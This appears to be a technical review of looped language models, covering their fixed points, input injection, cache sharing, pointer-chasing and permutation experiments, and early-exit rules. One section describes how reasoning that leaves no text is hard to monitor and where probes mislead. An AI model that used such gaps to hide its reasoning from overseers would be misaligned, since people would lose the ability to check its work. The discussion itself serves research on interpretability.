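Recent looped language models run a limited number of passes instead of solving for the fixed point. Examples include Huginn (Geiping et al., 2025), which has 3.5 billion parameters, Ouro (Zhu et al., 2025) and Parcae (Prairie et al., 2026). Huginn and Parcae run opening layers once to prepare the text, then repeat a block of layers, then run closing layers once to produce the prediction. Ouro repeats its whole stack of layers.

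Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, compared these three models with Retrofitted Llama, which McLeish and colleagues made by converting Llama 3.2 1B:

| Model | Opening, looped and closing layers | Typical passes in training | Layers applied in total | Input injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | 132 | Yes |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | 96 | No |
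| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | 60 | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | 200 | Yes |

### Why the loop needs its input at every pass

Input injection means feeding the original input into the looped block again at every pass:

$$h_{r+1} = S(h_r, e)$$

Here $h_r$ contains the vectors of all tokens after $r$ passes, and $e$ is the output of the opening layers. The weights and $e$ stay the same on every pass, so if one pass counts as one time step, the system is autonomous for a given text. A different text gives a different $e$, and therefore a different system with its own long-run behaviour.

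A one-number version is $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + e$, which settles at $2e$. With $e = 3$, starting at 0 gives 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and starting at 10 gives 8, 7 and 6.5. Both sequences approach 6, so the limit depends on the input $e$ but not on the starting value. This is why a model like Huginn can start its loop from random numbers.

Without $e$, the starting state has to carry the input, and every start decays to 0. Inputs of 3 and 5 shrink to 0.003 and 0.005 after ten passes, so they become hard to distinguish. A loop without injection can't retain its input if every start leads to the same fixed point. It could retain its input if it had several fixed points and the start determined which one it reached, or if it didn't contract at all, as in $x_{t+1} = x_t$.

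Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, trained small models of about 100 million parameters with exactly five passes. With injection, perplexity on WikiText rose from 20.6 at five passes to 26.1 at 64, while without injection it rose from 39.9 to 9,349. The models differ in another way, because the researchers froze the embeddings and the opening layer in the one without injection. Still, the size of the increase without injection suggests that repeated passes destroyed most of the information in the state.

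The designs inject the input differently. Huginn joins the state and the input into one long vector and multiplies that vector by a learned matrix. Parcae multiplies each number in the state by a learned factor between 0 and 1, then adds a transformed copy of the input. What remains of the old state can point in the same direction as the new input and amplify it. In the one-number example, the old state and the input each contribute 3 at the fixed point, which doubles the input's effect.

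In models with Parcae's kind of injection, Huang and colleagues measured amplification of 2.2 to 3.4 times, increasing with model size. Removing the part of the old state that lies along the input lowered validation perplexity by 0.3–1.4%. The largest model's average benchmark score barely improved, from 59.22% to 59.26%.

### A separate fixed point for each layer

To see which models settle, Blayney and colleagues ran all four for 128 passes on 256 random GSM8K problems with their reference solutions. For every layer $l$ in the loop, they measured the distance between its output at pass $r$ and its output at pass 128:

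$$\lVert h_{l,r} - h_{l,128} \rVert$$

Huginn, Retrofitted Llama and Parcae quickly came close to their states at pass 128, while Ouro kept drifting. The distance to the pass-128 state is zero at pass 128 for every model, so only an early drop is evidence of convergence.

Small changes from one pass to the next do not show that the state is converging to a fixed point. Ouro's changes fell to a low level, but it never reached one. Even steps that shrink towards zero can add up without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... does.

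Ouro normally makes only four passes, so pass 128 is far outside its intended use. But Parcae converges even though its training used only about eight passes on average, so a short loop in training doesn't by itself prevent convergence.

When a whole pass through the loop leaves the state unchanged, the state after each layer also repeats at every pass, though it usually differs from one layer to the next. The earlier toy rule, whose target alternates between 1 and -1, behaves this way if its two steps are the two layers of a looped block. In the long run, the state is 1/3 after one layer and -1/3 after the other, so it changes at every layer but is at a fixed point of the whole pass.

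Blayney and colleagues prove that this holds for any looped block at a fixed point. In a plot of Retrofitted Llama's states, later passes repeat the same closed path. Blayney and colleagues also prove that a layer's attention pattern can change only in proportion to the change in its input, so attention settles when the stream does. Each layer's attention stayed very similar across the first eight passes, even in Ouro.

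### What makes a loop converge?

Blayney and colleagues tested randomly initialized 12-layer models, with five initializations per design, to separate the effects of architecture from those of training. Most arrangements of layer normalization gave a stable fixed point with input injection, and none did without it. Ouro's arrangement was unstable even with injection, so adding injection to Ouro might not be enough to make it settle.

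In one design without injection, the stream kept growing, so each pass changed its direction less and less, as can happen in ordinary transformers. The design therefore appeared to converge when judged only by cosine similarity.

A formula from Prairie and colleagues partly explains why injection helps:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B e + R(x_t, e)$$

The matrix $A$ carries over the old state, $B$ brings in the input, and $R$ contains everything nonlinear that the layers add. Without $R$, the state would converge from every starting point only if the spectral radius of $A$ (the size of its largest eigenvalue) were below 1. In a model without injection, $A$ is the identity matrix, whose spectral radius is exactly 1.

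Trained models with injection had values well below 1:

| Model | Spectral radius of $A$ |
|---|---|
| Huginn | 0.24 |
| Retrofitted TinyLlama | 0.45 |
| Retrofitted Llama | 0.48 |
| Retrofitted OLMo-2 | 0.52 |

Huginn's value is hard to interpret because Huginn normalizes the residual stream itself, which the formula doesn't account for. The formula doesn't apply to Ouro for the same reason.

Even for the retrofitted models, these numbers leave out $R$, which includes the transformer layers. The toy rule that moves halfway to a fixed target carries over the whole old state, so its $A$ is 1, but it still converges because its update subtracts half of that state. Conversely, if $A$ is 0.5 and the update adds $0.8x$, the state grows by a factor of 1.3 per pass. The Jacobian of the whole pass is a better guide to stability near a fixed point. In random-weight models with pre-LayerNorm, injection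 moved the Jacobian's eigenvalues below 1 in magnitude.

A controlled experiment provides stronger evidence that the carry-over matters. Blayney and colleagues trained versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae in which a single number, $\rho$, replaced $A$. Training used a random number of passes, with a mean of 8 and a maximum of 16. When $\rho$ was 0.25, the length of the state and the perplexity remained stable well beyond 16 passes. When $\rho$ was 1, the state kept growing, and perplexity rose when the number of passes was outside the training range. Training was otherwise nearly identical, so the carry-over probably caused the difference, at least in this small model.

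### Stages of inference within each pass

Lad and colleagues proposed that an ordinary transformer goes through stages of inference, from joining tokens into words to sharpening a prediction. A looped model could spread these stages over all its passes or repeat them in each pass. To find out which, Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its attention. Their mixing score is 0 if each token attends to only one token and 1 if it attends equally to itself and all earlier ones.

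The scores formed a pattern that repeated in every pass. Once a model has converged, this is inevitable, because each layer receives the same input every time. The more interesting question is whether one pass resembles the full depth of an ordinary transformer. For each looped model, the researchers calculated the correlation between its mixing scores and those of an ordinary model:

| Looped model | Ordinary model | Correlation |
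|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.89 |
| Parcae 770M | Parcae trained with one pass | 0.81 |
| Ouro 1.4B | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.47 |
| Huginn | Llama 3.2 1B | -0.24 |

Retrofitted Llama unsurprisingly has the highest correlation, since it inherited its layers from the model in the comparison. The calculation also includes the opening and closing layers, which run only once. They make up 8 of the 14 layers in Retrofitted Llama's profile and 12 of the 18 in Parcae's, so they could produce a high correlation even if the looped layers behaved differently. Ouro has no such layers and was trained from random weights, so its moderate correlation is the clearest evidence that a looped block can develop these stages by itself.

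Huginn's normalization may explain why the model differs, since it prevents the very large activations that shape attention in many ordinary transformers. When Blayney and colleagues removed the source of such activations from Retrofitted Llama by setting the output of its second layer's MLP to zero, its stages no longer resembled Llama's either.

Ouro lacks closing layers, so each pass ends with a state close to a next-token prediction. In later passes, the logit lens becomes less accurate over the early layers and then recovers, which suggests that those layers convert the state back into a form that the rest of the loop can use. When the models run for more passes than were used in training, Ouro's stages drift, while those of Retrofitted Llama stay the same.

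### Orbits and sliders

Geiping and colleagues found that some tokens in Huginn don't settle. Some follow orbits, in which the token's state keeps circling through similar values, and others are sliders, in which the state keeps moving in one direction. The rule $x_{t+1} = -x_t + 3$ gives an orbit, since a start at 1 alternates between 1 and 2 forever. The rule $x_{t+1} = x_t + 3$ gives a slider. An orbit differs from the closed path that a converged loop traces through its layers, because in an orbit the state also changes from one pass to the next.

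Blayney and colleagues looked for both in the GSM8K test set by comparing each token's state over 128 passes with its final state. Only about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to settle. With a long system prompt that describes a thoughtful assistant, the share rose to 0.14%, and 2.8% of problems contained at least one such token. With padding of the same length in place of the prompt, the share was 0.05%, so the prompt's length alone doesn't explain the increase. Such tokens were even rarer in Retrofitted Llama.

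However, the test would miss small orbits. It counts a token as settled if the cosine similarity between its state and its final state is at least 0.95 in 90% of passes, which allows the two to differ by an angle of up to 18 degrees. Blayney and colleagues chose these thresholds by eye and warn that the exact percentages depend on them, but orbits and sliders remained rare under other settings.

### Can a converging model discard its intermediate results?

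If a looped model reaches a fixed point, its states from earlier passes should matter less than its final state. Huang and colleagues used this idea to predict when a looped model can save memory. To generate text efficiently, a transformer stores each earlier token's keys and values, which are the vectors that attention reads. A looped model normally stores a new set for each looped layer at every pass. Their models have one opening layer, two looped layers and one closing layer, so five passes require 12 sets per token. Keeping only the last pass's sets for the looped layers reduces this to 4.

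This changes which keys and values a new token uses. During training, each token's first pass uses the other tokens' keys and values from their first pass. With the smaller cache, even the new token's first pass uses those from the earlier tokens' last pass. Huang and colleagues prove that this makes no difference in the limit if the earlier tokens' keys and values settle, a small difference in them has only a limited effect on the new token, and each pass is a contraction. A contraction shrinks the distance between any two possible states of the new token by at least some fixed factor.

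Suppose a new token follows $x_{r+1} = 0.5x_r + c_r$, where $c_r$ is the contribution of the earlier tokens:

| Pass | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution as earlier tokens settle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| New token's state | 1 | 2.5 | 4.25 | 5.13 | 5.56 |
| State if the contribution is 3 throughout | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 5.63 | 5.81 |

Once the contributions match, the difference halves with each application and both states approach 6. If the rule kept the whole old state instead of half, a difference of 3 would remain.

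The lemma shows that convergence is sufficient for discarding the intermediate caches, but not that it is necessary. A model that hardly used attention inside the loop could also work with the smaller cache, even without converging. The prediction that only converging models can discard these caches therefore needs experimental support.

Huang and colleagues cite results from Schwethelm and colleagues that fit the prediction. Sharing the last pass's cache barely affected Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K, but accuracy collapsed in Ouro at four passes. Since Huginn and Ouro differ in many other ways, a better test is to vary the training of one design. With 1.6 billion parameters and five passes at test time, the GSM8K scores were:

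| Number of passes in training | Full cache | Last pass only |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 50.6% | 21.2% |
| Random, from Huginn's distribution, averaging 5 | 44.1% | 47.6% |
| Random, from a learned distribution that stays broad | 50.3% | 47.9% |

Each row describes a single training run, so differences of a few points may be noise, but the fall from 50.6% to 21.2% is much too large to be noise.

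But the model trained at a fixed depth may still have a fixed point. In smaller versions of the first two models in the table, Huang and colleagues checked 304 stretches of text for convergence with a very strict test, allowing up to 1,024 passes. The fixed-depth model met this test on 206 of them and the random-depth model on 191. The last token reached nearly the same final state whether the earlier tokens had fully settled before it began or all tokens settled together. The two runs started from independent random states, and their final states typically agreed to within one part in a million, which is good evidence of an attractor.

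The models differed in how close they were to their fixed points after five passes. Freezing the earlier tokens at that point, instead of letting them converge, shifted the last token's final state by 27% in the fixed-depth model but only 3.3% in the random-depth model. So whether a model can discard its intermediate caches depends on how close it is to its fixed point when it stores them, not just on whether it would eventually converge.

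Individual tokens also settle at different rates. In a small Huginn-style model, Huang and colleagues counted a token as converged once its vector changed by less than 2% per pass and stayed below that threshold through pass 32. All but two of 13,709 tokens converged. Later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones, and a token's position in the text was only weakly related to when it settled (rank correlation 0.14).

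A state that changes by only 2% in one pass can still be far from its fixed point. If each change were 0.9 times as large as the one before, the later changes would add up to another 18%. For stretches of text that passed the strict test in the random-depth model, the earlier tokens needed a median of 114 passes to settle. After the five passes these models normally use, the fixed point only approximates the actual state.

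### Training a model towards its fixed point

Random training depths help because they penalize states that get worse with further passes. Huang and colleagues found that computing gradients through only the last two passes could have a similar effect, even when every training run used five passes. Increasing the number of passes to 64 then raised the small model's perplexity by 2%, compared with 27% when gradients went through all five. Keeping only the last cache raised it by 3%, compared with 22%.

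They suggest that with the shorter calculation, the model cannot coordinate a special role for each pass. It learns to turn whatever state reaches the last two passes into a good prediction, which favours states that more passes leave unchanged. However, perplexity at five passes rose from 20.6 to 22.3. Most of this increase disappeared when they combined random depths with gradients through at least the last four passes.

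The formula for deep equilibrium models shows why the last few passes can be enough to approximate the gradient near a fixed point. In the example where the full effect is 2, the last two passes account for 1.5 and the last four for 1.875. But calculating the gradient entirely from the last state made training collapse from the start, because an untrained model has no suitable fixed point.

### Should looped models have fixed points at all?

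Huang and colleagues divide the field into researchers who train models towards fixed points and use many passes, and those who use a small fixed number of passes without aiming for convergence. They place Ouro and Loopie in the second group. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Loopie with only two passes. Loopie applies each layer twice before moving on to the next, instead of repeating the whole stack.

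Gao and colleagues say they use two passes to limit training compute, not because they object to fixed points. $N$ passes multiply computation by about $N$, so they argue that Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters and 32 passes, should compete with an ordinary model of 112 billion parameters. In their tests, the marginal benefit of repetition was greatest at two passes. They don't rule out more passes where computation at inference is cheap. Two passes leave little room for convergence, since even the toy rule that moves halfway to its target covers only three quarters of the distance in two steps. After the two passes, Loopie applies a different layer.

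Converging models can also be faster to train, besides needing a smaller cache. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their 1.6-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, they reused the final states from the answers it had generated instead of repeating all the passes. This halved the time to compute each update. Accuracy on GSM8K was 61.7%, compared with 63.2% when all the passes were repeated.

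Skipping the path altogether works less well. Using a small trained network to predict a prompt's final states directly made processing a long prompt up to 1.79 times faster, but it lowered the average benchmark score by 1.0 point for the smallest model and 4.5 points for the largest. Both models have final states, but the network predicted the larger model's less well.

Training a model to reach a fixed point can also reduce its performance at the intended number of passes. With the full cache and five passes, the 1.6-billion-parameter model reached a WikiText perplexity of 8.99 after fixed-depth training, 9.23 with Huginn's random depths and 9.11 with the learned distribution. These differences are small, and the learned distribution nearly matched fixed-depth training on GSM8K.

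A fixed point could limit reasoning, because passes after convergence add nothing new. A model that counts its passes can't be at a fixed point while the count is rising. It could count to ten and then stop, but its state would have to record both the current count and when to stop. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether convergence helps or limits a model on reasoning tasks.

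## What do looped transformers compute with their extra passes?

Extra passes should help most with problems whose steps depend on each other, because each pass can start from the result of the previous one. Researchers can most easily check whether trained models use their passes this way by testing them on puzzles whose intermediate results are all known.

### Following a chain of pointers

Suppose a prompt states that A points to D, D to B, B to F, F to C, and C to itself, and the task is to find the node four links after A. A looped model could store the current node and look up the next one at every pass. Alternatively, it could store an entry for every node, starting with the node it points to, and at each pass replace each entry with the entry of the node listed there. Each pass would then double the number of links that every entry covers.

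| Passes | One link per pass: current node | Doubling: entry for A | Doubling: entry for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | D | F |
| 1 | D | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | C |
| 3 | F | C | C |
| 4 | C | C | C |

Doubling finds C in two passes instead of four, and would cover 1,000 links in ten passes instead of 1,000. Both methods apply the same rule at every pass, so one set of weights is enough. An ordinary transformer would have to learn the rule separately in every layer that uses it.

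Causal attention can hinder doubling. If "A points to D" comes before "D points to B" in the prompt, the tokens of the earlier statement can't attend to the later one. The last token can attend to the whole list, so the model can always follow the chain one link at a time at that position.

### What looping makes possible in theory

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several theorems about looped transformers. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) showed that looping can turn even a shallow transformer into a programmable computer. They chose the weights by hand and put the program and its data in the input.

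In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), Saunshi and colleagues prove that each pass can simulate one step of chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. They also argue that looping could be more powerful, because one pass can produce several "latent thoughts" at once. However, a loop can't add new tokens to store its results, as a written chain does, so it has to fit everything into the vectors it already has.

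Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that a transformer can decide whether a path connects two nodes of a graph if its number of layers grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, no fixed number of layers can do this for inputs of every length. The pointer example shows where the logarithm comes from, since doubling the length of the chain adds one pass. The limit on fixed depth matters only for very long inputs. If one layer could do one doubling, 20 layers would cover a chain of a million links.

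As with the gradient-descent constructions, none of these theorems establishes that training finds such weights.

### Which method does training find?

Sesodia and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of the pointer problem. Each prompt lists the links of a random cycle through 16 nodes in shuffled order, then gives a starting node and a number of hops. The model has to name the node it reaches after that many hops. If 3 leads to 11, 11 to 6, 6 to 2 and 2 to 9, the answer for four hops from 3 is 9. The number of hops ranges up to 15, and training provides no labels for the nodes along the way.

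Their main looped model applies four layers eight times and has 3.2 million parameters. They compared it with an ordinary transformer of 32 separate layers and 25.7 million parameters. Five training runs of each model, at three learning rates, gave these results:

| Learning rate | Looped runs that solved the task | Ordinary runs that solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
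| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

At the middle learning rate the two models did almost equally well, so the looped model's main advantage is that it tolerates a higher rate. Weight sharing may not be the only reason, because the researchers set the output matrices of the looped model's blocks to zero before training, to stabilize it, but did not do this for the ordinary model. On cycles of 32 nodes, both models mostly failed. One of three looped runs solved up to six hops, and no ordinary run got past one hop.

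Sesodia and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the residual stream at the token just before the answer to identify each node on the route. In one looped run, the first three nodes of a four-hop route became readable after layers 8, 11 and 15, and the answer after layer 16, a pattern the researchers call a staircase. In an ordinary model that solved the task, the same four nodes became readable only at layers 26, 28, 29 and 30. Its earlier layers may still have contributed, because the probes would not detect computation at other token positions.

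The looped models followed the chain link by link instead of doubling. A model with 16 passes advanced about one hop per pass in two of three runs, and a model with four passes made several hops per pass. On a 16-node cycle, twelve hops forward lead to the same node as four hops backward, but the 16-pass model didn't take the shorter route. The probes found all twelve forward nodes and little trace of the backward route.

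A probe can detect information the model never uses, so the researchers also replaced the state near the answer with the state from a prompt that had the same cycle but a different starting node. In most runs, when they did this after the second pass or later, the model almost always completed the other prompt's route.

This experiment shows that the replaced state determines which route the model completes. It doesn't show that the state represents the current node, because a state that contained only the starting node, or already contained the final answer, could give the same result.

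A second experiment tested this directly by taking the state from a prompt with the same starting node but a different cycle. If the state contains the current node, the model should continue from that node along the links in its own prompt. Only one of five runs of the eight-pass model did this more often than chance, in at most 19% of cases. One possible reason is that the state contains the next link's position in the prompt, which would be wrong if the links were listed in a different order. The claim that the model uses the staircase step by step is therefore still only partly tested.

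Sesodia and colleagues did not run their models for more passes than in training. The models add a learned vector to the state before each pass to mark the pass number, and no such vector exists for passes beyond those used in training. When the researchers trained the eight-pass model without these vectors, three of four runs still solved the task.

### More passes than in training

Extra passes can complete a computation that ran out of time, but they can also ruin the result. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, gave small looped models lists of permutations, which are like instructions for shuffling cups. The models had to give the combined result after every item in the list. The average accuracy on lists of 32 items depended on the number of passes at test time:

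| Passes | Four objects, trained with about 8 passes | Five objects, trained with 32 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38% | 13% |
| 8 | 69% | 26% |
| 16 | 97% | 51% |
| 24 | 91% | 78% |
| 32 | 85% | 99% |
| 48 | 78% | not reported |

These models also worked through the list in order, at a speed that depended on how many passes they had in training. Models trained with one pass per item solved one item per pass, and those trained with half or a quarter as many passes solved two or four items per pass. For the models in the middle column, the number of passes grew only with the logarithm of the list's length, which is enough for a doubling method. They still worked in order, at about two items per pass, so they ran out of passes before the end of a long list. More passes at test time let them finish it.

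Theoretical difficulty did not predict which tasks the models could learn. Zhang and colleagues compared all 120 permutations of five objects with a subset of 60 that is just as hard in complexity theory. About a third of runs learned to chain permutations from the subset, but none learned the full set with the usual curriculum. When the models first practised combining two permutations, all ten runs learned the full set, so the obstacle was the number of combinations to learn.

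*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) studies chains of facts that a model has to recall from its weights. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model has to recall that John Lennon performed it and then that Yoko Ono was his spouse. If only the early layers of an ordinary transformer store the second fact, the model can't look it up after finding Lennon. In experiments with invented facts, some facts appeared in training only individually, never in chains. An eight-layer ordinary transformer never learned to chain these facts, although it could find the intermediate entity. A four-layer block applied twice, which uses the same amount of computation, learned to chain them.

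More passes also let models handle longer chains of facts. Models trained on chains of up to 12 facts could handle 14 if they had trained with six passes and 19 if they had trained with eight, but only with extra passes at test time. Beyond a certain number of passes, the correct answer's lead over its strongest competitor began to shrink, even with input injection. Researchers call this overthinking, a term they also use for some late reversals in ordinary models.

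A model trained to give the right answer after eight passes may not still give it after 30, unless that answer lies at a stable fixed point. Blayney and colleagues cite language-model results that fit this, in which Ouro, which has no fixed point, gets worse when run for more passes than in training, while Huginn stays the same or improves.

### How can a state near a fixed point do useful work?

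In the pointer example, C points to itself, so both methods reach a fixed point there. Skipping a pass after that would not change the answer, even though the earlier passes computed it. A test that removes passes near the end therefore can't show whether the model computed the answer in steps.

Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem in 50 small looped models. Skipping one pass never changed a correct answer, yet the models' accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0 to 100%. They instead recorded the pass after which each answer stopped changing, as others do with saturation layers. If the number of passes needed grows in proportion to the input length, the model works through the input in order. If it grows with the logarithm of the length, the model probably uses something like doubling, and if it stays constant, the model uses a shortcut or refines all answers together.

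Passes near a fixed point can also affect the result. Before the state settles, even a small step in a sensitive direction can change the prediction, and once it has settled, the fixed point can keep solved parts of the problem from changing. Zhang and colleagues tested this by copying the states for the solved part of one list into a run on another list. One model returned to the correct answers for the second list 99% of the time, so its solved positions behaved like attractors that depend on the input. Another model kept the copied answers at least 97% of the time. Both had learned to work through the list in order, so solving a problem step by step doesn't require self-correction. A similar swap of states between texts would test whether ordinary models correct themselves.

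### Do extra passes help language models?

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) tested Huginn with different numbers of passes. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, accuracy rose from 23% with four passes to 38% with 32 (guessing gives 25%). On GSM8K, it rose from 0% with one pass to 35% with 32. The one-pass score is not a fair baseline, because the model was trained with about 32 passes on average and does poorly even on easy tasks with only one.

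For a better comparison, the researchers trained a twin model on the same data with a single pass. After 180 billion tokens, the twin scored 1.8% on GSM8K and Huginn scored 9.0%. On SciQ, which mostly tests recall of scientific facts, the scores were proportionally closer, at 73% for the twin and 81% for Huginn. Huginn applied 132 layers to each token and the twin applied eight, so the comparison shows how much extra passes help at a given number of parameters, but not whether they are the best use of computation.

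Geiping and colleagues also suggest that Huginn has less capacity to memorize facts and more to reason about its context. When they supplied a relevant fact with each question, Huginn's accuracy on the OpenBookQA benchmark rose by 11 points. But Pythia 12B, which isn't looped, gained 12.6 points on the same test, so this result doesn't distinguish looped models from ordinary ones.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) reports that Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters match ordinary models with up to 12 billion. It attributes this to the models using knowledge better rather than having more of it. By the standard that Gao and colleagues also apply to Huginn, the larger Ouro model should compete with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters, so looping saves parameters but little or no computation.

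For a comparison at equal computation, researchers can apply the same number of layers in both models. Saunshi and colleagues trained language models that repeat a four-layer block up to 12 times, as well as ordinary models of the same total depth $D$. In both cases, accuracy followed

$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha \log D + \beta$$

so each doubling of depth added the same number of points. On a group of simple reasoning tasks, the slope $\alpha$ was 1.19 times as large for looping as for adding new layers. As Kohli and colleagues summarize the same work, the looped models reasoned better but were worse at memorizing and at predicting text.

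Zhang and colleagues varied how many layers share weights in models that always apply 12 layers. On lists of 64 permutations of four objects, a fully looped model scored 21%, while models of the same width with at least some separate weights scored 26–32%. But when the researchers narrowed the models to keep the number of parameters constant, the model with 12 separate layers scored only 15%. Looping therefore helped when the number of parameters was fixed, but not when the width was fixed.

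Gao and colleagues claim that Loopie outperforms an ordinary model trained with the same compute, but they matched the two by training time. Loopie stores 27 layers and applies each twice, while the ordinary model has 48 layers. Storing fewer layers saves memory, which lets the hardware process larger batches more efficiently. Loopie can therefore do about 1.42 times as much computation per token in the same time. This is an advantage for anyone with similar hardware, but the comparison doesn't show that a repeated layer is as useful as a new one.

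### The search for a hidden chain of thought

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for intermediate results in Huginn's passes. They gave it problems such as 2 × 3 + 1 and told it to answer immediately. They expected that if the model reasoned in steps, a lens would find 6 first and 7 some passes later. In 67 problems that Huginn solved correctly, the intermediate result and the final answer both rose quickly in the lens's ranking during the first passes, with the final answer ranked higher. Around the sixth pass, the intermediate result moved ahead in most examples. The researchers don't explain why.

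The result also depended on the decoding method. After the last of the four looped layers, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "unity", but passing the same state through Huginn's closing layers before decoding it gave digits. After the first looped layer, the logit lens gave digits and the closing layers gave words such as "answer" and "clarification".

Lu and colleagues report little evidence of a hidden chain of thought but don't rule one out, and their test could easily miss one. Each pass has four layers, so Huginn could do the multiplication and the addition within one pass, as the models of Sesodia and colleagues sometimes made several hops at once. Sesodia and colleagues also found that the lens followed every hop in only one run for each number of passes they tested, while probes, which Lu and colleagues did not train, found the hops in most runs.

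Huginn's poor performance without written steps is a stronger reason to doubt that it does much reasoning in its passes. The passes help it write good reasoning, but they don't replace the written steps. On GSM8K, its accuracy without written steps rose from 3.1% with four passes to 4.9% with 32 and was no higher with 256. With written reasoning and 64 passes, its accuracy was 24.9%, or 38.1% with more lenient scoring.

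### Can anyone monitor reasoning that leaves no text?

Lu and colleagues describe written reasoning as easier to interpret but less efficient. Geiping and colleagues see an advantage in looping because it lets a model reason in ways that are hard to put into words, and they hope the model can explore several directions at once. Such reasoning would also be harder to monitor. Huginn produces only vectors between one token and the next, whereas a person or a program can read a written chain of thought, although the text may not reflect everything the model computes.

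Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro's reasoning traces agree with its final outputs better than a written chain of thought does. This could make the traces more trustworthy, but agreement alone doesn't make them informative. If every pass predicts the same answer, the traces show that answer but don't explain why the model chose it.

Probes can recover some of what happens between tokens. Blayney and colleagues trained probes to read the answers to multiple-choice science questions from Huginn's states. The probes' accuracy rose sharply over about the first ten passes and then levelled off, so the early passes made the answer easier to read. Zhang and colleagues' work implies that researchers monitoring a model should examine these early passes, because the states after convergence don't show how the model reached them.

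But training a probe requires labeled examples, so researchers must decide in advance what to look for. They know every node on the route in the cycle task, but they have no list of correct intermediate steps for ordinary text. Probes can mislead even when the correct steps are known. In the eight-pass models of Sesodia and colleagues, probes could still read a node for about two passes after the model had moved on to the next one. In one run of the 16-pass model, the probes failed to find six of the seven intermediate nodes on eight-hop routes, although the model answered 99% of the questions correctly.

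## Can computation stop once the layers have converged?

If a prediction has settled before the last layer, the remaining layers add computation time without changing it. Early exit produces the output from an intermediate layer or pass and skips the rest. Since a saturation layer can be identified only after a full run, an exit rule has to use the layers already computed to predict whether the remaining ones would change the answer.

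### When should a model stop?

Exit rules use four main signals:

| Signal | Typical rule: stop when | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The top token is far more probable than the second | A later layer overturns a confident prediction |
| Agreement | Two successive layers give nearly the same probabilities | The layers agree only for a while |
| Small change in the state | Two successive states are close together or nearly parallel | A small step changes the top token |
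| Learned halting | The scores of a trained unit add up to a threshold | Training produces poor scores |

Graves introduced learned halting for recurrent networks in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) applies it to residual layers. After each layer, a small unit outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the network stops once the total exceeds a threshold just below 1. With scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, it stops after the third layer.

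Without a penalty, training would tend to make the network run as long as possible to avoid errors. Graves therefore adds a "ponder cost" to the loss, equal to the number of layers used plus a remainder. The remainder is 1 minus the sum of all scores before the last. In the example, the cost is 3 + 0.6 = 3.6. The number of layers changes only in jumps, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly, but the remainder changes smoothly. Raising the first score to 0.2 lowers the cost to 3.5 and brings the network closer to stopping a layer earlier.

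*PonderNet* (2021) instead treats each score as the probability of stopping at that step if the network has not already stopped. The same three scores give overall probabilities of 0.1, 0.27 and 0.44 of stopping at the first, second and third steps, which leaves 0.19 for later steps. The training objective weights the prediction loss at each step by these overall probabilities.

### One exit rule, step by step

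Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, developed a rule known as CALM. They tested it on a T5 model, in which an encoder reads the input and an eight-layer decoder writes the output. They first trained the decoder to predict the next token from every layer, with more weight on the higher layers. To generate a token, the model then repeats these steps:

1. Run the next decoder layer.
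2. Convert the state into a probability for each token in the vocabulary.
3. Subtract the second-highest probability from the highest.
4. If the difference reaches the threshold, output the top token. Otherwise, continue with the next layer.

The threshold can fall as the text gets longer, because an early mistake can affect everything after it. Schuster and colleagues choose the threshold by testing it on sample texts. If new texts come from the same distribution as the samples, the average difference from the full model's output stays within a chosen limit with 95% probability.

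Skipped layers cause a problem for later tokens. Suppose one token exits after layer 3 and the next continues to layer 6. The attention in layer 6 needs a key and a value for the earlier token, which the model would normally compute from that token's state after layer 5. CALM copies the state after layer 3 and applies layer 6's key and value matrices to it. The model can do this for all skipped layers in parallel because they use the same copied state.

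This approximation worked well. On news summaries, the full model scored 38.32 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, and the model with copied states scored 38.24. Copying the finished keys and values instead lowered the score to 23.02.

"Confident Adaptive Language Modeling" (CALM) tests this with an oracle that stops at the first layer whose top token matches the final layer's. The oracle needed only 1.53 of the eight layers on average, but a real rule can't know the final layer's token in advance. CALM's confidence rule used 5.73 layers under a strict limit on changes to the summary, and 2.62 under a looser one. So under the strict limit, most of the layers it ran confirmed a prediction the model had already reached.

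The confidence rule made generation 1.41 times faster under the strict limit and 2.57 times faster under the looser one. Calculating probabilities for the whole vocabulary after every layer more than doubled the decoder's arithmetic under the strict limit, but generation was still faster because the next layer can start while this calculation runs.

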